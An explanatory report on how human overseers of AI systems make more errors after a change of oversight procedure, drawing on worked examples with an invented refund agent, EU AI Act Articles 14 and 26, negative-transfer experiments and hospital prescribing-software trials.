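# Human error after a change of oversight procedure for AI systems, and how to stage the rollout

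## What an oversight procedure is and what counts as an error

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of people, called overseers, who check, approve, correct or stop what the system does. Companies, hospitals and public bodies rely on it where a software mistake could harm someone's finances, health or legal rights. An oversight procedure is the set of rules, steps and software screens that overseers use to do this work. A procedure may change because, for example, a new law takes effect, a manager buys a new tool or the AI is updated. Overseers who knew the old procedure well then have to learn the new one on real cases, and they may make more mistakes until they have. Go-live is the moment a new procedure starts to govern real work, and the transition period runs from go-live until error rates settle at a new level. Whether errors appear to rise during that period, and by how much,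 depends on what one counts as an error.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce the risks it poses. They consider oversight effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. An organisation can require sign-off on every form and follow all its own rules, yet still fall short of this standard if the people signing off cannot recognise a bad output or have no power to stop it. Gaube and colleagues warn that such oversight creates an illusion of control, because people are responsible for preventing harm without having the means to do so.

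### Three common forms of oversight

Suppose a mail-order firm uses an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to manage customers' accounts. Each week the agent proposes about 1,000 refunds, address changes and account closures. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

If the firm requires approval before an action, every proposal waits in a queue. The overseer reads each one, opens the customer's record, and approves or rejects it. The agent does nothing while it waits, so refunds stop when the overseer goes to lunch.

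Under live monitoring, the agent acts without waiting for approval, while the overseer watches a running list of its actions and can press a button to halt it. If the overseer goes to lunch, every action goes through, whereas none would if each needed approval. This can also happen while the overseer is at the desk, because people are poorly suited to long stretches of passive watching. As Gaube and colleagues point out, they cannot stay vigilant.

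In a review of samples, the overseer checks actions after the agent has completed them. On Monday, for example, the overseer might draw 50 of last week's 1,000 actions at random and judge each one. If 20 of the 1,000 were harmful, the sample will contain one of them on average. The review comes too late to stop a parcel from going to the wrong address, but it can reveal a pattern, so that the firm can correct the agent or the rules.

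Gaube and colleagues divide oversight differently, by what the intervention changes. Real-time oversight halts or corrects single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. Systemic oversight leads to retraining or redesign, often based on data from days or weeks of use. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Approval and live monitoring are real-time oversight, while sample review mostly informs systemic oversight. A new screen for front-line overseers can therefore weaken systemic oversight too. If overseers no longer write down why they rejected a proposal, whoever retrains the agent loses that information.

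### What software adds, and what can change

Suppose the mail-order firm uses approval before action, the easiest form to count. Its overseer sees the agent's proposals only through software, which shapes the decisions in ways that are easy to overlook. The software puts the cases in order, perhaps oldest first or riskiest first, and so determines whether the overseer is still fresh when the hardest ones arrive. Its defaults determine, for example, whether a proposal that nobody answers within an hour lapses or goes through. It raises alerts, such as a red flag on any refund above €200, which draw attention to some cases and perhaps away from the rest. It also keeps the log from which the firm will later count its errors.

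A change of procedure can touch any of the following:

- The rule. Refunds above €200 used to need a look at the customer's history; now all refunds above €50 do, or a second overseer must agree.
- The order of steps. The overseer used to decide and then write a reason, and now has to write the reason before the buttons appear.
- The screen. "Reject" sits where "approve" used to be.
- The workload. The 1,000 proposals become 1,500, or the same 1,000 go to fewer people.
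- The AI itself. A new version of the agent makes different mistakes and explains its proposals in a different style.

Real projects tend to make several of these changes at once, and then nobody can tell which one affected the error rate. It also isn't obvious in advance which changes are safe. Even requiring a second signature can carry a risk that responsibility becomes unclear between two designated overseers, as Gaube and colleagues found when they applied their documentation template to a hiring case.

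A change of oversight procedure can cause an error by weakening or removing any of the conditions an overseer needs to stop a harmful proposal. For example, a thief who has taken over a customer's e-mail account asks for a new delivery address an hour after resetting the password, and the agent proposes to make the change. The overseer can stop it only if the password reset appears on her screen, she notices it, she understands what it suggests, she has the authority to reject the proposal, and the rejection takes effect before the parcel leaves. Gaube and colleagues call the three monitoring conditions information availability, detection and interpretation, and the two intervention conditions oversight capability and intervention feasibility. A redesign that hides the reset behind a second tab interferes with detection, a rule that only a supervisor may reject address changes removes capability,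 and a slower queue removes feasibility. All three failures look the same in the log, although the overseer has not become worse at judging proposals in any of them.

### Misses, needless blocks, procedural errors and delay

Every wrong decision on a proposed AI action is either a miss or a needless block. A miss is a harmful or wrong action that the overseer lets through, and a needless block is a harmless action that the overseer stops or sends back.

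A procedural error is a required step that the overseer skips, does wrongly or leaves unrecorded, whether or not the final decision was right. Approving a sound refund without opening the customer's history, when the rule requires it, is only a procedural error. Nobody could skip a step before the firm introduced it, so the error count for a new step starts at zero at go-live and can only go up. A rise is a sign that people are still learning the step, but weak evidence that their decisions have become worse. The rise still matters, because a skipped check may do no damage for weeks, until a case comes along in which it would have caught a problem.

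Delay is a decision that comes too late for the work. Suppose the firm has set aside 20 hours a week for an overseer to review 1,000 refund proposals. At one minute each, they take just under 17 hours. If the new screen stretches each decision to 90 seconds, they take 25 hours, so the overseer gets through only 800, the backlog grows by 200 a week, and customers wait for their refunds. Delay would be worse under live monitoring, because a halt that comes after the action has finished is a miss. Delay can also lead to misses under approval if the overseer starts clicking faster to clear the backlog, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the time per decision.

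### Fewer errors and twice the harm

Now let 20 of the agent's 1,000 weekly proposals be harmful and 980 harmless, and let the firm change its procedure.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10% of 20 = 2 | 20% of 20 = 4 |
| Needless blocks | 5% of 980 = 49 | 3% of 980 = about 29 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 51 | about 33 |

A manager who tracks total errors will report that they fell by about a third, even though twice as many harmful actions reach customers. This happens because harmless proposals outnumber harmful ones by 49 to 1, so a small change in the rate of needless blocks outweighs a large change in the rate of misses. Other everyday signs would also reassure the manager. The share of the overseer's rejections that are justified rises from 27% (18 of 67) to 35% (16 of about 45), and colleagues will have fewer needless rejections to complain about.

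Whether the change was a mistake depends on how much harm a miss does. Suppose one miss does as much harm as *k* needless blocks. The weekly harm, measured in needless blocks, is then 2*k* + 49 before the change and about 4*k* + 29 after it, so the new procedure is better only if *k* is below about 10. It may well be better if a miss means a €30 refund to the wrong person. If a miss means a customer permanently loses an account, *k* is probably far above 10, in which case the change has made things worse.

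The same four percentages contain one more piece of information. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. In the standard mathematical version each proposal strikes the overseer as more or less suspicious. Harmful ones look more suspicious on average, but the two groups overlap, and the overseer rejects whatever lies above some threshold. Performance then has two separate ingredients, namely how well the overseer tells the groups apart and where the threshold sits. The usual measure of telling apart is

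*d′* = *z*(share of harmful actions stopped) − *z*(share of harmless actions stopped),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Before the change *d′* is 1.282 + 1.645, or about 2.93. After it, *d′* is 0.842 + 1.881, or about 2.72. So the overseer has become slightly worse at telling harmful from harmless, and also more lenient. Had only the threshold moved, a block rate of 3% would have gone with a miss rate of about 15%, which is three misses a week. Roughly one of the two extra misses therefore comes from leniency and the other from poorer discrimination. The split assumes bell curves of equal width, and nobody should lean on it too hard, but the two problems call for different remedies. Leniency may yield to a clearer instruction. Poorer discrimination needs practice or a better screen.

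Different types of error also moved in opposite directions in a real hospital trial of new software. A single total for errors can hide such changes, because a rise in one type can offset a fall in another, so a firm does better to track misses, needless blocks, procedural errors and delay separately.

### Why a recorded rate can mislead

So far the firm has known which of its 1,000 actions were harmful. In practice it has a log and some complaints, and what it can count is

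recorded misses = harmful actions × miss rate × share of misses that somebody records.

Only the miss rate reflects the overseer's performance, and it also depends on the mix of cases. Suppose she misses 5% of plain harmful proposals and 30% of disguised ones. With 16 plain and 4 disguised proposals a week, she misses 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 of the 20, which is the 10% in the table. If the mix shifts to 8 plain and 12 disguised, perhaps because the firm starts the new procedure on its most troublesome accounts, she misses 0.4 + 3.6 = 4, or 20%. Her overall miss rate has doubled even though her miss rate for each type is unchanged.

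An update to the AI in the same week as the new procedure can raise the overseer's miss rate while reducing the number of harmful actions that reach customers. Suppose the updated agent no longer makes 12 of the 16 plain mistakes but still makes all the disguised ones. The overseer now faces 8 harmful proposals and misses 1.4 of them on average, down from 2, but her miss rate has risen from 10% to 17.5%. The update caused both changes, so it would be wrong to blame the new procedure for the higher rate or credit it with the lower number.

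A new procedure can also change how many misses get recorded. If overseers used to report a miss by e-mail, and did so half the time, then a new screen with a "report" button that everybody uses will double the recorded misses from one a week to two, even if the actual number stays the same. A manager can produce the same rise without changing the software by promising before go-live that reports will not count against anyone. A drop in reporting is more dangerous. Overseers who are struggling in the first weeks, or afraid of looking slow, may report less just when they miss more, so the number of recorded misses stays flat.

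The measured miss rate also varies by chance. An overseer who sees 20 harmful actions a week and has a constant true miss rate of 10% will still miss four or more of them in about 13 weeks out of 100. The firm therefore places seeded cases, which are test cases with a known right answer, among the real ones.

### Why many procedures are about to change

Many organisations in the European Union will have to write or rewrite oversight procedures by August 2028 because of the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI. The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement, and Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. A program that ranks job applicants will often fall under Annex III, but the mail-order agent would probably fall outside both annexes.

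*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers, the companies that put such systems on the market, to build them so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, monitor them, interpret their output, override them and stop them safely. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, the Act also requires approval before action. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, border, migration and asylum work.

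*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, applies to deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk within the meaning of the Act, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months may be too short for a firm that wants to compare error rates before and after a change, because it needs the earlier logs until the transition period ends. Neither article sets a tolerable rate of misses or covers what happens to that rate while overseers are learning.

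According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance focuses on how much the AI actually influences employment decisions, so a formal human signature will not necessarily take a system out of the high-risk class.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, though the Commission may limit Article 14 for some products where other Union law protects people equally well. Both new dates still stood as of 20 November 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates do not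 depend on when the standards appear, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

Under the European Union's amended rules, the Act applies to systems already in use before those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. For many private firms, then, redesigning the AI will trigger the new oversight duties. Their overseers may get a new system and a new procedure at about the same time, and the error rate from those weeks will not show which of the two caused any change.

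## Laboratory experiments on changed procedures and controls

In a laboratory, unlike in most real rollouts, researchers can change a single key or rule, keep everything else the same and count the mistakes. Psychologists have done this for decades, mostly with students and military recruits at keyboards, and some of their participants did worse after a change than they had as beginners. This is negative transfer, in which habits learned on an old task worsen performance on a new one. None of the experiments below involved overseeing an AI system, so they are better evidence of why errors rise after a change than of how much they would rise among overseers.

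### How practice can cause errors

In her first week, the overseer at the mail-order firm thinks about every step. She reads that a customer wants €80 back, checks the order number against the record, decides that the refund is fine, looks for the approve button, finds it at the lower left and clicks. By her tenth week, she sees a small refund with a matching number and clicks at the lower left. She has built up a schema, a stored outline of a familiar kind of situation that includes what to expect and what to do. The schema saves her a lot of time, but it becomes a problem when the firm puts "reject" where "approve" used to be.

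Woltz and Gardner, in *Errors in Skilled Performance*, a report to the US Air Force on their work in 1993, explain such slips with a theory by the psychologist John Anderson. In his theory a skill consists of production rules, each of which pairs a condition with an action. The overseer's first-week rules might look like this:

- IF the refund is small and the order number matches, THEN decide to approve.
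- IF the decision is to approve, THEN move the pointer to the lower left.
- IF the pointer is at the lower left, THEN click.

With practice, rules that always follow one another merge into one, a process Anderson calls composition. The overseer then has a single rule: IF the refund is small and the order number matches, THEN click at the lower left. The overseer no longer decides to approve as a separate step. Each use also strengthens a rule, so it triggers more easily.

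After the redesign, the overseer still sees a small refund, a matching number and a grey button at the lower left, but the word on the button is different. The screen still meets most of the old rule's conditions, and a partial match can be enough to trigger a strong rule. She clicks the button and rejects a valid refund. She may well not notice, because her merged routine no longer includes a step where she thinks "approve" and could compare that thought with the label.

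If this account is right, people who have practised longer should make more errors after a change, and make them quickly and without noticing. This prediction is odd because practice normally makes people more accurate.

### Recruits who did worse than beginners

Woltz and Gardner tested the prediction on Air Force recruits on their eleventh day of basic training. The recruits had to reduce three digits, each a 1, 2 or 3, to a single digit. Two equal digits become that digit, and two different digits become whichever of 1, 2 and 3 is missing. The recruits worked from left to right, so 113 became 13 and then 2. The order in which the two rules apply is the problem's rule sequence, which for 113 is "same, then different". The 24 problems had four rule sequences among them.

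In the first study, every recruit practised on 12 problems for 192 trials. Some recruits got problems from all four sequences and others from only two. Everyone then worked through all 24 problems. Woltz and Gardner analysed data from 402 recruits, after excluding 77 whose results suggested they were not trying.

New digits in a familiar sequence added only about 50 milliseconds to response times and one percentage point to the error rate. An unfamiliar sequence added about 300 milliseconds and five percentage points, even though the recruits had practised both rules equally often. So they had mostly learned an order of steps. An overseer in the same position would cope well with an unfamiliar customer, but less well with a familiar customer whose case now requires the steps in a different order.

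The second study, with 667 recruits after exclusions, varied the amount of practice from 24 to 192 trials. In the test that followed, the most practised group answered about 200 milliseconds faster than the least practised, but made more errors on unfamiliar sequences. Woltz and Gardner report an error rate of about 20% on unfamiliar sequences after training, compared with 10% on new sequences at the start of training. This suggests that practice increased errors on unfamiliar sequences.

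Part of the doubling may come from haste rather than habit. During training, Woltz and Gardner told people to answer as fast as they could while getting 90% right, so a practised person may have been answering at a speed that a beginner would not have tried. The result is still relevant to oversight, because an overseer with a growing queue is also in a hurry.

*Memory for Order of Operations in the Acquisition and Transfer of Sequential Cognitive Skills*, the published account of this work, covers three studies and compares the errors to the Einstellung effect, in which people stick to a familiar solution after the problem has changed. Memory for sequences also seemed to develop fairly early in practice. If the same is true of overseers, relatively new staff, and not only veterans, may carry old habits into a new procedure.

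### Errors that people did not notice

An error is usually harmless if the overseer notices it at once and can still take it back. To find out how many errors people notice, Woltz and Gardner gave students a harder version of the puzzle, with four rules and four digits. For instance, two digits that differ by two become the number between them, and two neighbouring digits become the next in the series. Under the four rules, 9687 becomes 687, then 77, then 7. Near the end of the experiment, they told the students to aim for 100% accuracy and let them press the space bar to retake any problem they thought they had got wrong, as long as they had not yet answered the next one. A wrong answer counted as an undetected error if the student did not press the space bar.

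One group of students practised for 1,320 trials and another for 360. Both groups made undetected errors 4% to 6% of the time on most kinds of problem, but the highly practised group made them about 10% of the time on unfamiliar sequences. The highly practised students made these errors as quickly as they gave correct answers, whereas the less practised students were much slower on such errors. Working through a problem and getting it wrong takes time, so the fast errors look more like the result of completing an old routine.

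The space bar is an imperfect measure of error detection. In a questionnaire, 63% of the highly practised students said that they had corrected every error they noticed, against 81% of the others, so some errors counted as "undetected" were ones that students had noticed but not bothered to correct. However, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and the results stayed the same when Woltz and Gardner removed the four students who had done this most.

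A follow-up with 49 students tested the partial-match theory more strictly. Some of the unfamiliar sequences began with the same two steps as a practised one and differed only in the third, while others began in an unfamiliar way. If partial matches cause the errors, sequences with a familiar beginning should produce more of them, but the two kinds produced about the same number. Only the speed of the errors supported the theory, since undetected errors after a familiar beginning were again as fast as correct answers. So partial matching probably explains the fast errors, and something else, perhaps unfamiliarity itself, must explain many of the rest.

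It is also uncertain whether the steps fuse into a single routine. Gardner, Woltz and Bell (2002), in *Representation of memory for order of mental operations in cognitive tasks*, found in their first experiment that a chain, in which each step prompts the next, fitted the data better than a merged routine. The two accounts mostly agree on what happens when a firm changes its procedure, because in both a familiar beginning leads to the old ending. They might differ on remedies, because a pause or prompt between the steps of a chain might give the overseer a chance to stop, whereas a fully merged routine would continue.

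People may not know which routines they have. When Woltz and Gardner asked 24 students whether a problem used a rule sequence they had practiced over four sessions, the students were right about 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Overseers asked which of their habits will clash with a new screen are therefore unlikely to identify them all. Asking them how absent-minded they are may not help either, because questionnaires about everyday slips did not predict undetected errors in pilot data. However, Gardner, Gyll and Woltz (2000) found that people prone to these errors in one skill tend to be prone to them in another, and attributed the errors mainly to difficulty turning attention away from familiar operations.

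### Swapped keys

A death at a steelworks led Besnard and Cacitti (2005) to study what happens when familiar controls change, in *Interface Changes Causing Accidents*. They had 20 students use a computer to sort bananas, pears, cherries and strawberries into boxes of three and then empty the full boxes into a container. *Negative Transfer in Task-based Human Reliability Analysis* (Bolton, Riabova and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Return key chose the next fruit, the right arrow moved to its box, Enter put the fruit in and Tab emptied a full box.

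Each student first completed 108 cycles without an error. Then one group got the same four keys with different functions: the arrow now chose the fruit, Enter moved to the box, Tab put the fruit in and Return emptied the box. The other group got a different control on the screen. Besnard and Cacitti had told the students about the change. These are the average numbers of errors per student in the three trials that followed:

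| | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped keys | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| On-screen control | 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Students with swapped keys made six times as many errors, although they knew the keys had changed. Telling overseers about a new button layout by e-mail will therefore not be enough to prevent slips. The errors were still rare. If a trial covered all 36 pieces of fruit, it took at least 84 key presses, so 2.3 errors is fewer than three per hundred presses.

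The comparison probably overstates the effect of habit. Pointing at something on a screen may be easier than remembering four keys. A third group that learned the swapped keys from scratch would have shown how much of the difference came from the keys being harder to use. With 20 students, the exact ratio is also unreliable.

Another experiment, reported in *Interference between cognitive skills*, suggests why swapping two controls is worse than introducing a wholly new one. People learned a set of responses to a set of cues, then had to give the same responses to the same cues in new pairings. The old responses kept coming to mind. Whether a person gave the wrong response depended on whether she recognised it as out of place, which is hard when every old response is still correct for some other cue. An overseer whose two buttons have traded places faces the same difficulty. If she instead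 had to drag each proposal into one of two boxes, a habitual click at the lower left would not land on a button.

### How long the habit lasts

With swapped keys, errors fell from 2.3 to 1.3 over three trials. Learning usually slows with practice, so this drop doesn't show how low the students' errors would eventually have fallen. In *Interference between cognitive skills*, old responses still intruded after a week away from the task, most of all during the warm-up at the start of the test. If the same is true of overseers, their first cases after a weekend or a holiday would need closer watching than the rest.

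Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in the second part of *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, tested a more drastic change. Their participants learned to find letters from one set among letters from another. After long practice, the two sets swapped roles, and participants had to look for the letters they had learned to ignore. They did worse than when they first started and needed extensive retraining to recover. The closest parallel in oversight would be a warning colour that changes its meaning. If red used to mark risky refunds and now marks refunds that another program has already checked, overseers have to learn to ignore red.

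In a real rollout, overseers may also have to switch back and forth between the old and new procedures during a hybrid period when both are in use. The same person might handle refunds on the new screen and address changes on the old one. *Retroactive Transfer Phenomena in Alternating User Interfaces* (Raissi, Dimara and colleagues, 2020) examines whether a new layout makes people worse at the old one. The researchers first asked six people about times when they had switched between programs, devices or keyboards and back again. Of the 71 cases they recalled, performance on the return was worse in 33 and better in 18. One recurring mistake was pressing the shortcut for "quit" instead of "select all", because Q and A swap places between French and English keyboards.

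Raissi and colleagues then had people tap symbols in a grid of 18 on a tablet as fast as they could, and analysed results from 54 people. One group used the same layout throughout, with breaks. The other two groups switched to a layout in which four or eight symbols had moved, returned to the original, and then repeated both steps, spending about ten minutes on each step. On the first return to the original layout, people were 52 milliseconds slower per tap if four symbols had moved and 95 milliseconds slower if eight had. Those who had only taken a break were 37 milliseconds faster. When moved symbols were compared with unmoved ones, the slowdown averaged 108 milliseconds on the first return and 22 on the second, so people seem to get better at switching.

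Errors did not increase measurably. Raissi and colleagues suspect that they would in real work, where people think about the e-mail they are writing and pay less attention to the keys. This is plausible but untested. They also conclude that a few moved symbols slow people down across the whole layout, but their data support this only weakly, because the difference between the groups was not statistically significant for symbols that had stayed in place. For an overseer who handles 1,000 proposals a week, an extra tenth of a second per click adds less than two minutes. A hybrid period would be worrying mainly if it caused wrong clicks, and this experiment found no sign of that over about 50 minutes.

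### An attempt to predict the errors

If firms could calculate the extra errors from descriptions of the old and new screens, they would not have to discover them on real cases. Engineers already use a similar method, human reliability analysis, to estimate how likely people are to make errors in a given task. Bolton and colleagues have tried to include negative transfer in it.

They start from nine working conditions, such as time pressure, training and the quality of procedures. An analyst gives each one +1 if it helps the person, −1 if it hinders and 0 if it does neither. The sum *S* therefore runs from −9 to 9, and the probability of an error is

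*P* = 10^(*aS*² + *bS* + *c* + *d*),

where the four constants come from a large database of human errors and differ by type of mental work. For planning what to do next, *a* is 0.0052 and *b* is −0.2828.

The new part is a measure of similarity, the share of features prompting the old step that are still present. If four features prompted the old step and three remain, the similarity is 0.75. The model lowers *S* by up to two points in proportion to the similarity. If a planning error occurs, the simulated person carries out the old step. Under the best conditions, full similarity lowers *S* from 9 to 7, which makes a planning error about 2.5 times as likely under the formula.

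Bolton and colleagues applied this to the fruit-packing task. Their model predicted 1.84 errors with the original keys and 2.29 after the swap. They compare these figures with averages of 0.7 and 2.3 in Besnard and Cacitti's experiment and call both predictions accurate. The second prediction is close, but the 0.7 is the first-trial average of the students who had switched to the on-screen control, not an average for the original keys. Students with the original keys had just finished 108 cycles without an error, so the prediction of 1.84 is much too high for practised people before a change. The predicted rise of about a quarter is therefore too small.

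The paper also gives a range of 2 to 15 errors per person for the swapped keys, which cannot be right if the average was 2.3. Even if nine of ten students had made only two errors each and the tenth had made 15, the average would have been 3.3. The analysts set the size of the reduction in *S* by judgement, for a single task. A firm could use the similarity measure to rank planned changes by how closely the new situation resembles the old one, but it should not rely on the predicted error counts.

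Bolton and colleagues report finding no other published study that dealt explicitly with error rates and negative transfer. They overlooked at least Woltz, Gardner and Bell's *Negative Transfer Errors in Sequential Skills* (2000), but there are few such studies.

### Which oversight changes resemble swapped keys

A change is most likely to cause this kind of error if the overseer sees much the same thing as before and has to do something different. Changes at the mail-order firm vary a good deal in this respect:

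| Change | What the old habit leads to | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "Approve" and "reject" trade places | A click on the wrong button | A needless block, or a miss if she meant to reject |
| Unanswered proposals now go through, when they used to lapse | Leaving doubtful cases for later | A miss |
| Refunds between €50 and €200 now need a look at the customer's history | Approval without the look | A procedural error, and occasionally a miss |
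| The buttons appear only after she has written a reason | A search for buttons that aren't there yet | Delay |
| The same 1,000 proposals go to fewer people | Nothing that conflicts with the new procedure | None from negative transfer, though haste may cause others |

The changed default in the second row may be the most dangerous, because the overseer makes the error by doing nothing and so has no wrong click to notice. This is an inference from the mechanism, since the experiments all measured wrong actions, not omissions.

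Swapped buttons cause both kinds of wrong decision, but in very unequal numbers. Before any change, the overseer in the earlier example correctly approved 931 harmless proposals a week and correctly rejected 18 harmful ones. Suppose 2% of her clicks now land on the wrong button. Each week she will block about 19 harmless proposals by mistake, and customers will soon complain. She will also mistakenly approve a harmful proposal about once every three weeks, and perhaps nobody will report it. The complaints about needless blocks may be the only early sign that she is also approving more harmful proposals.

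It is hard to predict how large these effects would be among overseers, because some differences between the laboratory and the office would increase errors and others would reduce them. Overseers have had much more practice. At 1,000 proposals a week, the mail-order overseer passes the 1,320 practice trials of the highly practised group in Woltz and Gardner's space-bar experiment early in her second week, and by their results her old habits should be correspondingly stronger. She also learns about her errors late or never, whereas their participants saw the word "WRONG" and heard a tone after each wrong answer in training. Both differences suggest a larger or longer rise in errors than in the laboratory. On the other hand, she may spend a minute on each proposal, which gives her time to read the button, and the software may let her undo a click. A firm can also introduce an intermediate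 interface that changes only a few controls at a time, or train people by showing them the old and new steps side by side.

In one of Woltz and Gardner's experiments, each rule sequence always had its own colour and place on the screen during practice. Switching these cues between similar sequences after practice did not measurably increase undetected errors. People could still tell from the digits what to do, so new colours or a rearranged page may do little damage if the actions stay the same, although overseers may well dislike them. *The cognitive costs of upgrades* (2018) reviews several studies in which users disliked upgrades because the interface changed, and attributes the costs to negative transfer and the loss of automatic routines, among other causes. It offers a framework for these costs but does not measure how many errors an upgrade adds.

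The keyboard experiments are least informative about judgement, which is most of an overseer's work. There is some evidence that misleading experience also carries over when people solve problems. In *Production of Negative Transfer in a Problem Solving Task*, 72 students first worked on a problem that looked like the next one but had a different structure. They did worse on the next problem than people who worked only on that one, and this held for three pairs of problems. An updated AI could mislead overseers in the same way. If the old agent got address changes right whenever the postcode matched, the overseer has learned to trust a matching postcode. The new agent's proposals may look the same but be wrong for reasons unrelated to the postcode.

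However, such carry-over is not automatic. In *Asymmetric negative transfer effects of working memory training* (2023), people practised two memory tasks, one after the other, that involved recalling circles or letters in reverse order. Those who practised with circles first later did worse with letters, but practising with letters first did not harm the recall of circles. A firm that sees no rise in errors when overseers move from refunds to account closures may still see one when they move from account closures to refunds.

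## Hospital studies of errors before and after new software

Hospital staff resemble overseers learning a new procedure on real cases more closely than laboratory subjects do. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists are trained, they use software to make decisions with serious consequences, and their employers replace that software on a known date. Researchers can then use patients' records to count the mistakes made before and after the change. Most of these studies concern prescribing. A doctor writes an order that specifies the drug a patient should get, the dose, the frequency and the route, such as by mouth or into a vein, and any of these details can be wrong.

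### A trial in a children's hospital

In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) followed a 310-bed children's hospital in Australia as it replaced handwritten medication charts with prescribing software in 2016. They ran a stepped-wedge trial, in which wards switched to the software one after another in random order while those still on paper served as controls. Nine wards formed eight groups, which switched one week apart. The cancer and intensive care wards did not take part.

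Three pharmacists from outside the hospital then searched the records for errors. They reviewed 35,260 orders, of which 9,635 came from wards using paper, 16,734 from the first 70 days of software use and 8,891 from a sample taken a year later. They distinguished clinical errors, such as a wrong dose, from procedural errors in the way a doctor filled in the order. They also rated the harm each clinical error could have done. "Potentially harmful" errors here are those that could have caused at least temporary harm that needed treatment.

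| Errors per 100 orders | Paper | First 70 days | Adjusted ratio to paper | One year later | Adjusted ratio to paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clinical errors | 14.5 | 17.6 | 1.05 | 11.7 | 0.64 |
| Potentially harmful clinical errors | 3.7 | 4.9 | 1.62 | 3.4 | 0.93 |
| Procedural errors | 114.2 | 67.3 | 0.65 | not counted | – |

In the first 70 days after the switch from paper, the overall rate of clinical errors did not clearly change (the 95% confidence interval ran from an 8% drop to a 21% rise). Potentially harmful errors rose by 62%, with an interval from 28% to 104%, while procedural errors fell by 35%. A year later, clinical errors were 36% below their level on paper, but the potentially harmful ones had only returned to about their level on paper.

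Clinical and procedural errors combined fell by a third in the first 70 days, from about 129 to 85 per 100 orders, while dangerous mistakes became more common. Looking only at the total would have misled a manager, as it did the manager of the mail-order firm.

An earlier comparison, *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, had a similar result. Total errors fell by 57.5% to 66.1% on the three wards that got new software, mainly because procedural errors almost disappeared. But on one of those wards, clinical errors rose from 0.99 to 1.70 per admission. Software is good at preventing procedural errors because it can refuse an order with an empty field, but it is less able to detect that a completed order is wrong for the patient.

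### Why the raw and adjusted figures differ

The raw rate of clinical errors in the children's hospital rose by 21%, from 14.5 to 17.6 per 100 orders, but the adjusted rise was only 5%. For potentially harmful errors, the adjusted rise was larger than the raw one, at 62% compared with 33%.

A change in the mix of cases can change the raw error rate even if nobody performs any differently. In the trial, wards with different kinds of patient switched at different times, and the median patient age was about four and a half in the paper period and seven in the software period. Software orders also tended to come from later weeks, when errors might have been rising or falling for other reasons. Westbrook and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that accounted for age, ward, repeated orders for the same patient and any gradual trend over the weeks.

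The adjusted figures are better evidence than the raw ones, but the 62% is somewhat uncertain. If potentially harmful errors had risen by 62% and all clinical errors by only 5%, the harmful share of errors should have grown by about half, from 25% to roughly 39%. In the records it went from 25.2% to 27.6%. The 62% and 5% figures come from separate models, each with its own estimate of the trend over time, so they need not fit together exactly. Both the raw and the adjusted figures show a rise in potentially harmful errors, so it is fairly safe to say that there was one, but "between a third and two thirds" is a fairer estimate of its size than 62%.

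The model also assumes that the software had the same effect on every ward throughout the 70 days, so readers cannot tell from the published ratio whether errors peaked in the first week and then fell, or stayed high the whole time.

### Which errors rose, and how many staff noticed

Four types made up more than 90% of clinical errors in each period, and they behaved differently. These are the adjusted ratios to the paper period:

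| Type of error | First 70 days | One year later |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 1.22 | 0.79 |
| Wrong route | 1.65 | 0.44 |
| Duplicate drug | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Wrong frequency | 0.92 | 0.47 |

The duplicate orders are the most instructive errors for anyone designing a new procedure. Pharmacists told Westbrook and colleagues that doctors who wanted to correct an order would type a new one and forget to stop the original, so both remained active. A year of practice did not solve the problem. The error is an omission, like those that a changed default can cause on the overseer's screen.

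Using paper and electronic charts together during the changeover also contributed to errors. Some drugs appeared on both charts, and staff had to copy a patient's drugs back onto paper if the patient moved to a ward that had not switched yet. A few kinds of order, including some for insulin, stayed on paper permanently. Staff interviewed in the first weeks complained about the mixed systems and their own inexperience, although training had been mandatory.

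Records from the paper period showed signs that staff had noticed only 9.3% of clinical errors. The share rose to 15.4% in the first 70 days with the new software and 17.3% a year later. Staff may have checked more carefully or found typed orders easier to read, but the software may also simply have kept more traces of corrections.

A hospital that counted only the errors its staff noticed would have overestimated the increase. It would have recorded about 1.4 errors per 100 paper orders and 2.7 per 100 orders in the first 70 days with the new software. Its recorded rate would have nearly doubled, while the raw error rate rose by a fifth.

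Panels of doctors, nurses and pharmacists reviewed 368 errors in 172 patients and concluded that 21 of the patients had been harmed, one of them seriously. Eleven were harmed in the paper period and 10 in the software period. Fifteen of the 21 had suffered a dose error, so the rise in wrong doses matters more than its modest ratio suggests.

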